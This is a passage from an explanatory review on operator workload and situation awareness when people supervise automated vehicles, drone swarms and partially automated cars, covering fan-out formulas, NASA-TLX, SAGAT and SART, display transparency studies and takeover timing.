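- (59 × 20% + 1 × 150%) ÷ 60 = 22%

This hour is easy on average. But an operator cannot use more than 100% of their capacity, so during the bad minute the excess demand leads to delays, guesses and unfinished tasks. Unused capacity from the quiet minutes cannot be saved for the bad one. The quiet minutes may even make the bad minute worse, because the operator is not paying full attention when it begins.

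The concept of cognitive load fits this case if it describes moments rather than whole shifts. A designer then needs to limit how high demand rises and how long it stays high, and to give the operator something useful to do between peaks.

### Predicting load from a list of tasks

A task-network model is a simulation of people's work that engineers can run before any equipment exists. Analysts list the tasks, how long each takes, what triggers it and what follows. They also score how much seeing, hearing, thinking, speaking and moving each task involves. The software simulates the mission and adds up the scores of all the tasks under way at each moment. If the task times vary at random, repeated runs show how often workload peaks occur. The workload predictions for the Comanche helicopter came from an early version of this method.

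In this invented example, a pilot is checking a target when a message arrives:

| Task | Seeing | Hearing | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the target's identification | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Read the message | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Or hear the same message by radio | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose a person can manage a score of at most 7 in any column. Reading the message while checking the target brings the score for seeing to 10, above the limit. Hearing the message instead keeps every column at 7 or below. The total over all columns is 16 in both cases, so a single overall score would not show the difference.

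Like a timeline, a model can miss events that nobody expected, and its scores depend on judgement. Real people also postpone or skip tasks when they are busy, which lowers their load and may harm the mission. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, point out that the predictions of IMPRINT Pro, a widely used modelling tool, are fixed in advance and can't adjust to events, so it is hard to use where conditions keep changing. Such models are probably most reliable for comparing designs, since many of their errors will affect each design in the same way.

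### How many vehicles one person can handle

A much simpler prediction uses two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, divide interaction time by the sum of the two to get the share of a person's time that one vehicle takes up. With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15, the share is 15 ÷ 75, or one fifth, so one person can handle five vehicles. This number is called the fan-out, and the formula simplifies to:

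- fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1
- 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5

Vehicles often have to wait, for example while the person finishes with another one or works out what has happened. A later version of the formula adds this waiting to the interaction time. If each interaction involves 15 seconds of waiting, the fan-out falls to 3. If a more difficult environment then halves the neglect time as well, it falls to 2:

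- 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3
- 30 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 2

Even the first figure of 5 leaves no spare time, because five vehicles that each need 15 seconds of attention in every 75 take up all 75 seconds. Fan-out is therefore the number of vehicles at which the ratio of time required to time available reaches 1. With four vehicles the ratio would be 0.8, which leaves a little time for unexpected events. A pilot who also has to fly a fighter has less than 75 seconds available for the vehicles.

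The formula also assumes that vehicles need help one after another, but two may need it at once while the others need none. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, objected that the formula ignores false alarms, which also take up the person's time. The times also change with the number of vehicles. Vehicles wait longer as more of them queue for attention, and Olsen and Goodrich note that interaction takes more effort when a person has more vehicles to remember. They also note that trust affects neglect time, since people who distrust a robot step in sooner than they need to.

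Designers can improve the figure without helping anyone. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so a person can neglect it for longer, but it also takes longer to reach its destination.

Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, avoid this problem by measuring how many robots people can keep active and using the equation to calculate the interaction effort. This works well for comparing two existing interfaces, but it is less useful for a concept on paper, for which someone has to estimate both times in the equation.

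Recent changes in the number of vehicles may also affect cognitive load. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of drones flying in a group. After each clip, participants named the colour of a drone that had vanished and rated their load. Compared with when the group's size had stayed the same, they tended to rate their load higher when the group had just shrunk slightly and lower when it had just grown slightly. These small changes had little effect on accuracy.

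After jumps of eight drones or more, the differences in rated load disappeared. The researchers suggest that a large change makes people start afresh. However, they had hypothesized that larger jumps would move ratings further from normal, so this explanation needs a separate test. Participants also only had to watch, whereas people who direct drones spend much of their effort giving orders and solving problems.

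### One commander and a hundred vehicles

In November 2021, commanders directed swarms of about a hundred vehicles at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in the last field exercise of a DARPA programme called OFFSET. The formula seems to rule out one person directing that many, because if each vehicle needed 15 seconds of attention, its neglect time would have to be almost 25 minutes. Adams and colleagues studied two people who took turns commanding one team's small drones and wheeled robots. On the main days, the team fielded 81 to 93 real vehicles and added simulated ones.

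The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, looked down on a model of the town and assigned tasks such as surveying a building. Software chose suitable vehicles, planned their routes and sent drones home when their batteries ran low. The commander could also launch a plan prepared before the mission. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing this to a quarterback picking a play, since nobody could steer so many vehicles individually.

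With group orders, the number of separate decisions matters more than the number of vehicles. If one 15-second order sets 20 vehicles going, each vehicle takes 0.75 seconds of the commander's time. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, the formula gives a fan-out of 81.

Software estimated the commander's load every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted estimates of 60 or higher as overload. These made up 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates, or about half an hour in nearly 17 hours. The researchers concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

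A shift's average workload can hide a period of overload. On 17 November, network failures kept nearly all the real vehicles on the ground for the first part of a shift. The worst spell of overload came during this shift, when the commander spent 4 minutes and 15 seconds in the overload range while the team restarted the system and orders failed to go through. That spell accounted for about two thirds of the shift's overload estimates, but the shift's average was only 50.

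The commander's own ratings did not capture it either. The experimenter asked for a rating about every ten minutes, and the commander gave 18 out of 100 at 12:34 and 30 at 12:50, before and after that period. The rating due at 12:40, when the estimated load was also high, was not recorded because of a distraction.

The number of vehicles was a poor guide to load. The shift with the highest average load, 52, had only 26 simulated vehicles. The team ran it in a hotel conference room because of rain, had no speech data that day and filled in typical values, so the exact ranking is doubtful. The commanders' explanations of their load also had little to do with the number of vehicles. They said that they had to pick vehicles one by one when they couldn't trust the software to do it, and that colleagues talked to them while they worked. One described "flying blind" when position reports arrived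 at least half a minute late.

The figure of 3.2% deserves caution, mainly because Adams and colleagues could not measure visual load, which they expected to be one of the main sources of load. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so they used an average from a model of somebody supervising a single aircraft. Their estimates therefore could not show when the commander had too much to look at.

Stress also affected the estimates. About 15 minutes before a shift that important visitors would watch, one commander rated stress at the maximum. As the shift began, the software estimated physical load at 61, while the commander rated it at 18.

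Both commanders had also helped develop the system over four years, and colleagues changed batteries, monitored safety and kept the network running. The exercise is good evidence that a trained specialist with a support team can direct a large swarm, but weaker evidence about an ordinary operator.

A fighter pilot would have less help and would also have to fly an aircraft. Group orders would still reduce the load of moving drones, and pilots seem to want them. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) reports that German Air Force pilots who reviewed a mock-up display at a workshop asked for aircraft that fly as autonomously as possible and wanted to give instructions such as keeping half of the drones within a set distance. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026)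 shows the display with eight drones. It summarises each plan in a few bars and icons that turn yellow or red when something is wrong. The workshop collected pilots' opinions, and nobody has yet reported how much load the display causes in flight.

Group orders don't help with decisions that a person must make one at a time, so the earlier timeline for requests to fire still applies.

### Asking people: the NASA-TLX

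The most common way to measure load is to ask. The NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, has people rate six aspects of a task they have just done, each from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also compare the aspects in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their load. Six aspects make 15 pairs, and each aspect's weight is the number of times the person chose it. A pilot's answers might be:

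| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time demand | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score is 1,100 ÷ 15 = 73. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 340 ÷ 6 = 57. Both methods are accepted, so a TLX score means little unless the researchers state which they used.

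The questionnaire is cheap, and people can fill it in almost anywhere. But they do so after the task, as Hunt and colleagues point out, so it can't be used to warn anyone during the work. They also give a single rating for a period that may have included both boredom and panic. Load can cause frustration and poor performance, but so can other things, and TLX scores partly overlap with people's ratings of their own situation awareness.

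Overload has no fixed threshold score, so a score of 73 is most useful when compared with the same pilot's score on another design.

### Second tasks and signals from the body

A secondary task measures the capacity left over from the main task. In the detection response task, a standard test for drivers, the driver presses a button in response to a light, sound or vibration that occurs every three to five seconds. Slower or missed responses suggest a higher load. Olsen and Goodrich suggest mental arithmetic, among other tasks, for people who direct robots.

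The choice of extra task matters because people have separate pools of capacity. A test with lights may detect an overloaded visual channel that a test with sounds would miss. The extra task also adds to the load, and a conscientious participant may neglect the main task to do well at it. During real work, a designer can sometimes measure performance on a task that is already part of the job, such as how quickly a pilot answers routine radio calls.

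Cognitive load can be estimated from bodily signals without asking the person any questions. Under a higher load, the heart tends to beat faster and more regularly, and the pupils widen. The brain's electrical response to an unexpected sound becomes weaker, presumably because less attention is available for the sound. All of these signals can also change for other reasons, for example because fear speeds up the heart and darkness widens the pupils.

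| Measure | What it detects | Delay | Use during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Load as the person remembers it | Until the task ends | Only in a pause |
| Spoken rating | Load as the person feels it now | Seconds, but with gaps between ratings | Yes, though busy people may not answer |
| Secondary task | Spare capacity | Seconds, longer for a reliable average | Mostly in simulators and trials |
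| Heart | Arousal from load, stress or exertion | Seconds for heart rate, half a minute or more for its variability | Yes, with a chest strap |
| Pupils | Mental effort, but also changes in light | About a second | With an eye tracker and steady light |
| Brain's electrical activity | Attention, effort and drowsiness | Under a second for one response, longer for an average | Mostly in trials, since movement disturbs it |
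| Blood flow in the brain | Activity near the brain's surface | Several seconds | Mostly in trials |

The delay limits how a machine could use these signals. The OFFSET software based each estimate on the previous 30 seconds, so a pilot with 20 seconds to approve a shot would have approved it or run out of time before an estimate fully reflected the request. These measures can show designers which moments in a simulation were too demanding, but they are less suited to helping a person during such a moment.

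### Load in partially automated cars

The largest body of evidence on whether supervising a machine is less demanding than doing the work comes from studies of drivers. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. In partially automated driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. The table gives the difference in load between manual and partially automated driving in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small. Positive numbers mean manual driving was more demanding.

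| Type of measure | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| People's ratings | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
| Bodily signals | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Performance on a second task | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 |

Overall there was no detectable difference. Drivers tended to rate manual driving as more demanding, but their performance on a second task suggested it was less demanding. Nine of the ten results in the last row were reaction times in the detection response task. Vasta and Biondi warn that people may also respond slowly because they are underloaded. The only statistically significant result in the table could therefore mean that supervising the car was slightly more demanding, or that it was dull enough for drivers to stop paying attention. Vasta and Biondi advise researchers never to use this kind of test alone.

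Automation seems to have made driving less demanding mainly when drivers had something else to do. In the five studies that gave drivers another activity during both manual and automated driving, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding, by 0.58. In the twelve studies without another activity, the difference was 0.06.

Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the workload results, because smaller or less precise studies tended to report larger effects. Studies that found no effect may not have been published, which makes a large true difference even less likely.

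Partial automation most clearly affected where drivers looked. They looked away from the road and other driving-relevant areas more, by about half a standard deviation, with no sign of publication bias. They also did more unrelated things, such as using a phone. But this result came mainly from three simulator groups, and the difference on real roads was small and not significant.

A load measure shows how much of a driver's capacity is in use, but not what it is used for. A driver watching the road and a driver writing a message may have the same load. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look for other activities to escape boredom, which would bring their load back to normal but make them less ready for a hazard.

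An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), found a much larger reduction in load. On average, drivers rated their workload at 43.5% when driving manually, 38.6% when the car controlled only its speed and following distance, and 22.7% when it also steered. In the last case, drivers also completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car display as manual drivers did.

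The two reviews may differ because the older one included systems that let drivers stop watching the road. If so, a designer shouldn't expect automation that requires constant supervision to reduce workload much. The comparison is only suggestive, because the older review grouped together all cars that controlled both speed and steering, and based its workload averages only on ratings.

### Estimating load from the situation

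Another approach is to estimate load from what is happening around a person. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for submarine crew members who check cyber-security alerts alongside other duties. The submarine's computers already record how many vessels it is tracking and how often it manoeuvres. Under the proposed rules, more than 15 tracked vessels or at least three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high load. The software would then hold back all but the most serious alerts, which is a form of adaptive automation.

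This estimate is attractive for work under time pressure because it could rise as soon as the situation changes, and nobody has to wear sensors. But Conklin and colleagues present the link between these conditions and people's ability to review alerts as a hypothesis, and they have no test results yet. The thresholds still need to be checked against real performance.

Such rules would also measure the demands of the situation instead of the load on a particular person. A rested expert and an exhausted beginner tracking the same 16 vessels would get the same estimate. The rules might also have rated the OFFSET commander's worst four minutes as undemanding because almost nothing was in the air, even though the network was failing.

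## Situation awareness: what it is, how it is measured and whether it predicts performance

Situation awareness means perceiving what is important in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. Measures of cognitive load don't capture this, because they show only how hard a person is working. A pilot may be working hard on the wrong problem, or may feel relaxed because the display doesn't show that an uncrewed aircraft has picked the wrong target.

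### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Mica Endsley, who also developed goal-directed task analysis, set out these three levels in the late 1980s. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft asks its pilot for permission to fire at a contact labelled "hostile":

| Level | What the pilot needs to know | How awareness could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The identification is 40 seconds old, and two contacts have crossed paths since then | The pilot never notices the age of the identification |
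| Comprehension | The label may now be attached to the wrong aircraft | The pilot sees the age but does not connect it with the crossing |
| Projection | A friendly fighter will be close to the target when the missile arrives | The pilot assumes that the fighter will stay where it is |

Each failure needs a different remedy. Showing the age of the identification in larger digits would help a pilot who had overlooked it, but not one who had read it and drawn no conclusion from it. That pilot might need a warning that the two tracks had crossed. For the last failure, the display could show the friendly fighter's expected path.

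The levels do not always occur in this order. A pilot who expects a friendly fighter to return will look for it, so projection also guides perception. Some critics of Endsley's model instead describe awareness as a continuous cycle, in which expectations direct what people look for and what they find changes their expectations.

### Attention, knowledge, modes and teams

Attention is the effort of looking and thinking, while awareness is what a person gets from it. An eye tracker can show that the pilot looked at the identification for two seconds, but not whether the pilot noticed how old it was. Roth and colleagues therefore consider eye tracking a very indirect measure of awareness.

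General knowledge of a system is also different from situation awareness. A pilot may know from training that identifications become unreliable with age, without knowing that the current one is old. The crew of the *John S. McCain* lacked both kinds of knowledge. Better training could have taught them what the emergency button did, but they could have learned which station controlled the steering at that moment only from the display or a colleague.

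Knowing which station has control is an example of mode awareness, the part of situation awareness that covers the machine's current settings and what it will do next. The Patriot commander who ordered the launchers to "ready" in 2003 also needed mode awareness, because the system was in automatic firing mode.

Roth and colleagues use "shared awareness" for the overlap between team members' awareness, and "team awareness" for the awareness of each member. More overlap is not always better, since a helmsman does not need everything the radar operator knows, and two people can share the same mistake. Some researchers treat awareness as spread across people and equipment. For the Tornado shootdown, they would ask more about why the wider picture of the airspace did not reach the Patriot crew than about what the crew failed to realise.

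### Explaining accidents in a circle

After a collision, an investigator might say that the crew had lost situation awareness. As with overload, the explanation is circular if the only evidence for it is the accident. John Flach warned about this in 1995, and Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel later objected that such explanations are almost impossible to prove wrong. They can also be unfair, and *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, cautions that investigators can use the phrase "losing SA" to accuse people in hindsight.

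Researchers can measure situation awareness before they know the outcome. For example, they can stop a simulation just before a pilot answers a request to fire and ask the pilot where the friendly fighter is. Whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on what the pilot does next. Roth and colleagues also point out that awareness and outcome can differ. Someone may understand the situation but act wrongly because they have misread the rules of engagement, or do the right thing with a completely mistaken picture of the situation.

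This reply works for experiments but not for most accident reports, because nobody questioned the crew before the accident. It also makes the concept testable, since if awareness matters as much as its advocates believe, scores from such questions should be clearly associated with performance.

### Three ways to ask

Researchers most often use SAGAT, SPAM or SART. The sample questions here are for the wingman pilot:

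| | SAGAT | SPAM | SART |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people answer | While the simulation is frozen | While the task continues | After the task |
| Sample question | Which friendly aircraft are within 10 km of the target? | Which uncrewed aircraft will run low on fuel first? | How complex was the situation, from 1 to 7? |
| Displays | Hidden | Visible | Not needed |
| Result | Share of correct answers | Time taken to answer correctly | The person's own ratings |

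For SAGAT, analysts first work out what the participant needs to know and write questions about it. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* advises that questions be relevant and clear, with answers that can be marked definitely right or wrong. During the test, the simulation stops without warning, the screens go blank, and the participant answers from memory. The researchers compare the answers with the true state of the simulation and then restart it. In *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), an experiment with a simulated nuclear plant, participants wrote down approximate pressures and temperatures and the state of important valves and pumps. They also judged what accident was happening and where the fault was.

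*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, leaving three to six minutes between freezes, and limiting each freeze to two minutes. It also recommends asking about 10 to 15 questions per freeze and reporting the three levels of situation awareness separately.

The pauses in SAGAT seem to do little harm. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) covered 243 studies, and none of the 11 that looked for harm from SAGAT found worse performance or higher workload. But the questions may still change awareness itself, because a pilot who has just been asked about fuel may watch it more closely afterwards.

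Freezing a simulation causes a particular problem under time pressure. If the pilot has 20 seconds to answer a request, a two-minute pause in the middle gives them much more time to think. A test team could freeze some runs to measure awareness and leave others uninterrupted to measure decisions, but it cannot freeze a real flight.

SPAM, which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic control, questions the pilot without freezing the simulation. A signal indicates that a question is waiting, and the question appears once the pilot accepts it. The delay before accepting measures workload, and the time taken to answer correctly measures awareness. The pilot may look at the displays, because someone who knows exactly where to find a fact may be as well prepared as someone who remembers it.

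SPAM's questions add another task, however, and Endsley reports that 6 of 15 studies found they harmed performance or raised workload. A busy pilot can also put off a question until things calm down, so SPAM may measure awareness just after the moment the designer most wanted to study.

SART requires no freeze and no questions written for the particular task. People rate ten aspects of the situation in three groups. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply covers how alert and focused the person was, how they divided their attention, and how much capacity they had to spare. Understanding covers the amount and quality of the information and how familiar the situation seemed. The usual formula adds up the ratings in each group:

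- awareness = understanding + supply − demand

People can complete the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) quickly after a real flight, but they cannot mark themselves down for something they never noticed. A pilot unaware of a friendly fighter near the target may report an excellent understanding of the situation. Success can also raise the ratings, even if it was due to luck. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes one study that recorded people's accuracy and confidence. SART scores rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased.

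The SART formula also mixes awareness with workload, because it subtracts demand. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), people who assisted automated vehicles remotely had lower SART scores when a second task was more demanding. They may have known less about the vehicles, but their scores would have fallen even if they had known just as much.

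Confidence is still worth measuring, because a pilot who misunderstands the situation but feels sure of it has no reason to check. Researchers can detect such overconfidence by comparing people's confidence ratings with their answers to factual questions about the situation.

Roth and colleagues describe US Army tests in which expert observers noticed lapses that neither SPAM nor SART revealed. Participants overlooked a threat that passed through a sensor's view and a message that a friendly unit was under fire.

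According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), situation awareness is a common requirement for systems under test, but testers have no standard way to measure it. The requirement should therefore specify the measurement method and the questions as well as the pass mark.

### Do awareness scores predict performance?

Endsley's 2021 review compared how well SAGAT and SPAM detect expected differences, such as those between experts and beginners or between two displays. SAGAT detected them in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, and in 85.5% of all 152 SAGAT studies. SPAM detected them in 64% of studies. The review found that both methods predicted performance about equally well.

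Endsley invented SAGAT, so it is useful that a group of mostly US Army researchers examined how the review reached its results on prediction. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that a paper received full marks if even one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant. Most papers reported several. They calculated that a typical study, with 24 people and a true correlation of 0.29, has a 41% chance of finding a significant result in one test. With three independent tests:

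- chance of at least one significant result = 1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 0.79

A paper could therefore improve its mark just by reporting more tests. Endsley's overall average correlation of 0.46 also left out results that were neither significant nor close to it. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the mean fell to 0.29.

Endsley argued, correctly, that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, but researchers have to decide what is relevant before they see the results. If they count only supporting results as relevant, no result can count against the theory, which brings back the circularity that measurement was supposed to remove.

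A broader meta-analysis by Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) combined 678 effects from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The mean correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a person in the top half for awareness has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if there were no association. Individual correlations plausibly ranged from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings higher awareness scores may go with slightly worse performance.

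*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association between situation awareness and performance as moderate and positive. The association is probably real, but too weak on average for an awareness score to replace a measure of performance.

The weak correlation between measured awareness and performance could reflect a problem with the tests or with the theory. A few badly chosen questions will predict little, even if awareness matters a great deal. Performance also depends on skill and time, so a pilot who understands the situation only two seconds before impact may be unable to act on it. Bakdash and colleagues conclude that improving awareness may not improve performance much, and suggest revising the main theories. Correlations alone can't settle this, because differences between people don't show what would happen if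 everyone had a better display.

Awareness scores are most useful to a designer for finding out why a design fails. Suppose pilots in a simulator approve too many shots at friendly aircraft. If SAGAT shows that they did not know the identifications were old, the team should change the display. If they knew and approved the shots anyway, the cause is more likely the rules, the training or the time available.

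### A vibrating vest at Cranfield

An experiment at Cranfield University in England shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to monitor a simulated autonomous car and drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles or drones converged on the monitored vehicle. Participants pressed a key when they felt ready, then reported how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order.

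They did this with camera views on screens, with a vest that vibrated to indicate each hazard's position while the screens were off, and with both. Each person completed three trials in each of the six conditions. After every trial they filled in SART and the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. The averages were:

| Vehicle | Information from | Awareness (SART) | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
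| Car | Screens | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| Car | Vest | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| Car | Both | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Drone | Screens | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Drone | Vest | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Drone | Both | 21.5 | 5.8 |

Awareness scores were lower (p = 0.017) and workload was higher (p < 0.001) for the drone than for the car. The vest raised awareness scores with or without the screens but had no significant effect on workload (p = 0.46).

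The separate SART ratings make the difference between car and drone look less like a difference in awareness. Averaged over the three displays, the drone's score was 3.8 points lower. Using the published averages, this breaks down as:

- higher demand: −4.6
- lower understanding: −1.8
- higher supply: +2.6

The largest part of the drop came from people judging the drone task to be more demanding. These judgements correlated closely with their workload ratings (0.55 to 0.90 across the six conditions), so the lower awareness and higher workload are partly the same finding. People also reported understanding the drone's situation less well, and that difference was significant on its own.

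The vest's results also need to be broken down by group of ratings. Over half of the gain from using the vest alone came from lower ratings of demand, and its effect on understanding was not significant (p = 0.092). Using the vest and screens together improved understanding compared with using the screens alone (p = 0.009). Wang and colleagues recommend analysing the groups of ratings separately for reasons like this.

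People felt more aware with the screens off. The vest indicated where each hazard was, whereas with the screens they had to search four camera views for it. The two displays therefore differed in whether they gave the hazard's location directly, as well as in whether they used touch or vision. Arrows pointing to the hazards on the screens might have helped just as much, but the experiment did not test them.

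The published results also don't include the accuracy of participants' spoken reports, which would have shown whether those who felt more aware really knew more. Participants were students and research staff aged 24 to 35 with no time limit, so the results may not apply to a trained crew in a hurry. The drone task was harder than the car task in several ways at once. Hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with 8 on one level for the car, and the vest used a more complicated code for them. With 18 participants, the study could also have missed a modest increase in workload.

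Vibration is still a promising way to direct a pilot's attention when the pilot is already looking at something else. A vibrating vest can indicate where something is, but the pilot would need another source to find out whether it is hostile.

### Showing the machine's reasoning

The vest conveyed facts about the outside world, but a supervisor also needs to know about the machine. Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. For the wingman pilot, it might show which sensors led to the label "hostile" and where the software predicts the target will go.

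van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on such displays. Nine measured awareness, and their results were divided between improvement and no effect. In one experiment that used both SAGAT and SART, only SAGAT showed an improvement. Twelve of the 17 experiments tested people who were not experts in the task.

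The benefit of automation transparency seems to depend on where the information appears. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested transparency with licensed nuclear operators. When the display showed automatic activity beside the component it affected, operators responded faster and reported less workload. When separate displays described what plant-wide automation was doing, overall performance did not improve, and operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant, possibly because they were watching the automation instead.

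A series of Australian experiments comes closer to the pilot's task. In one of them, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A more transparent display also showed which conditions the software had considered, such as the environment along the route, and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. With the more transparent display, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

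In two earlier experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, transparency helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice, a difference that overall accuracy can hide. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people with a more transparent display checked the advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. An explanation can evidently reassure people without helping them find errors. This would be dangerous for a pilot approving shots, because accepting one wrong recommendation could kill somebody.

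Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from labelling each of the software's recommendations "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label was "somewhat", people rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice.

One alternative is to show the evidence without a recommendation, so that people must reach their own conclusion. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, tested this with a similar task. People seemed to examine the extra information more closely without a recommendation, but they decided faster and more accurately with one. The extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. These results are a reason not to assume that evidence alone keeps people better informed, although they might have been different with a less reliable recommender.

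### The cost of reading

Time pressure reduces how much a person can get from an explanation. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about uncrewed vehicles. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. Transparency improved accuracy overall but did not cancel the effect of the shorter time limit. The information was on the screen under both time limits, so people with 12 seconds probably could not process enough of it.

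The form of the information affects how much workload it adds. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, extra text raised people's workload ratings, apparently because they had more to read. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that decisions were faster and workload was lower with more transparency, and suggests this was because it used icons and graphics where other studies had used text.

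The robot display in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) took this compression further, reducing signs of human activity, radiation and sensor noise to three scores between 0 and 1. A warning sounded when a score rose. The 14 people analysed reported less workload and were quicker to change how they controlled the robot, but they did not find significantly more victims. These results are preliminary because the researchers compared 12 outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and none of the differences would have survived a strict correction. They also measured how much people trusted their own awareness, but not how accurate that awareness was.

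Designers can estimate the cost with the earlier timeline, in which the pilot needed 18 of the 20 seconds available to approve a shot. If the pilot makes all the same checks and also spends 4 seconds reading an explanation, the ratio of time required to time available rises above 1. If a few symbols that take 2 seconds to read replace the 6-second check of the target's identification, it falls:

- (18 + 4) ÷ 20 = 1.1
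- (18 − 6 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.7

The second design leaves 6 seconds to spare, but the pilot now depends on the software's summary of the evidence. The symbols should therefore include warning signs, such as how old the identification is or whether two sensors disagree.

Letting the pilot choose how much detail to see does not seem to avoid this decision. When students in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* could choose, they asked for more detail on 41% of missions and used the advice no more accurately than with a fixed display.

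A team can redraw symbols late in a programme only if the software keeps the evidence behind each label, not just the label. To find missing information before it has a simulator, the team can draft its SAGAT questions during the goal-directed task analysis and check on paper whether the planned system could supply each answer.

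## Handing control back to a person: how much time is enough

A clear display helps only a supervisor who is looking at it, and some machines allow the supervisor to look away. In conditionally automated driving, also called Level 3, the car steers, controls its speed and monitors the road, but only under certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. Meanwhile, the driver may read or watch a film. When the car detects that it is approaching a limit, such as a stretch without lane markings, it signals the driver to take over. The designer can choose how much warning the driver gets before this handover, which isn't possible for a failure that the machine does not announce.

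### From the request to stable control

Suppose a car on a motorway detects a crash that blocks its lane, seven seconds ahead at its present speed. In this invented example, the driver is reading:

| Seconds after request | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car beeps and displays a message |
| 0.8 | The driver looks up at the road |
| 1.6 | The driver's hands reach the wheel |
| 2.8 | The driver starts to steer towards the free lane |
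| 7 | The car would reach the crash |

The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input, so here it is 2.8 seconds. The time budget runs from the request to the moment when action is too late. Researchers usually measure it up to the collision itself, which is generous, because a driver who first turns the wheel half a second before impact will probably still crash. The takeover buffer is the time left for carrying out the manoeuvre:

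- takeover buffer = 7 − 2.8 = 4.2 seconds

This driver has both hands on the wheel after 1.6 seconds but does not control the car yet, since people can grab a wheel before they know why they need it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, cite studies in which the time drivers took to ready their hands and feet hardly differed between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore stop timing at the first deliberate input, which researchers commonly define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

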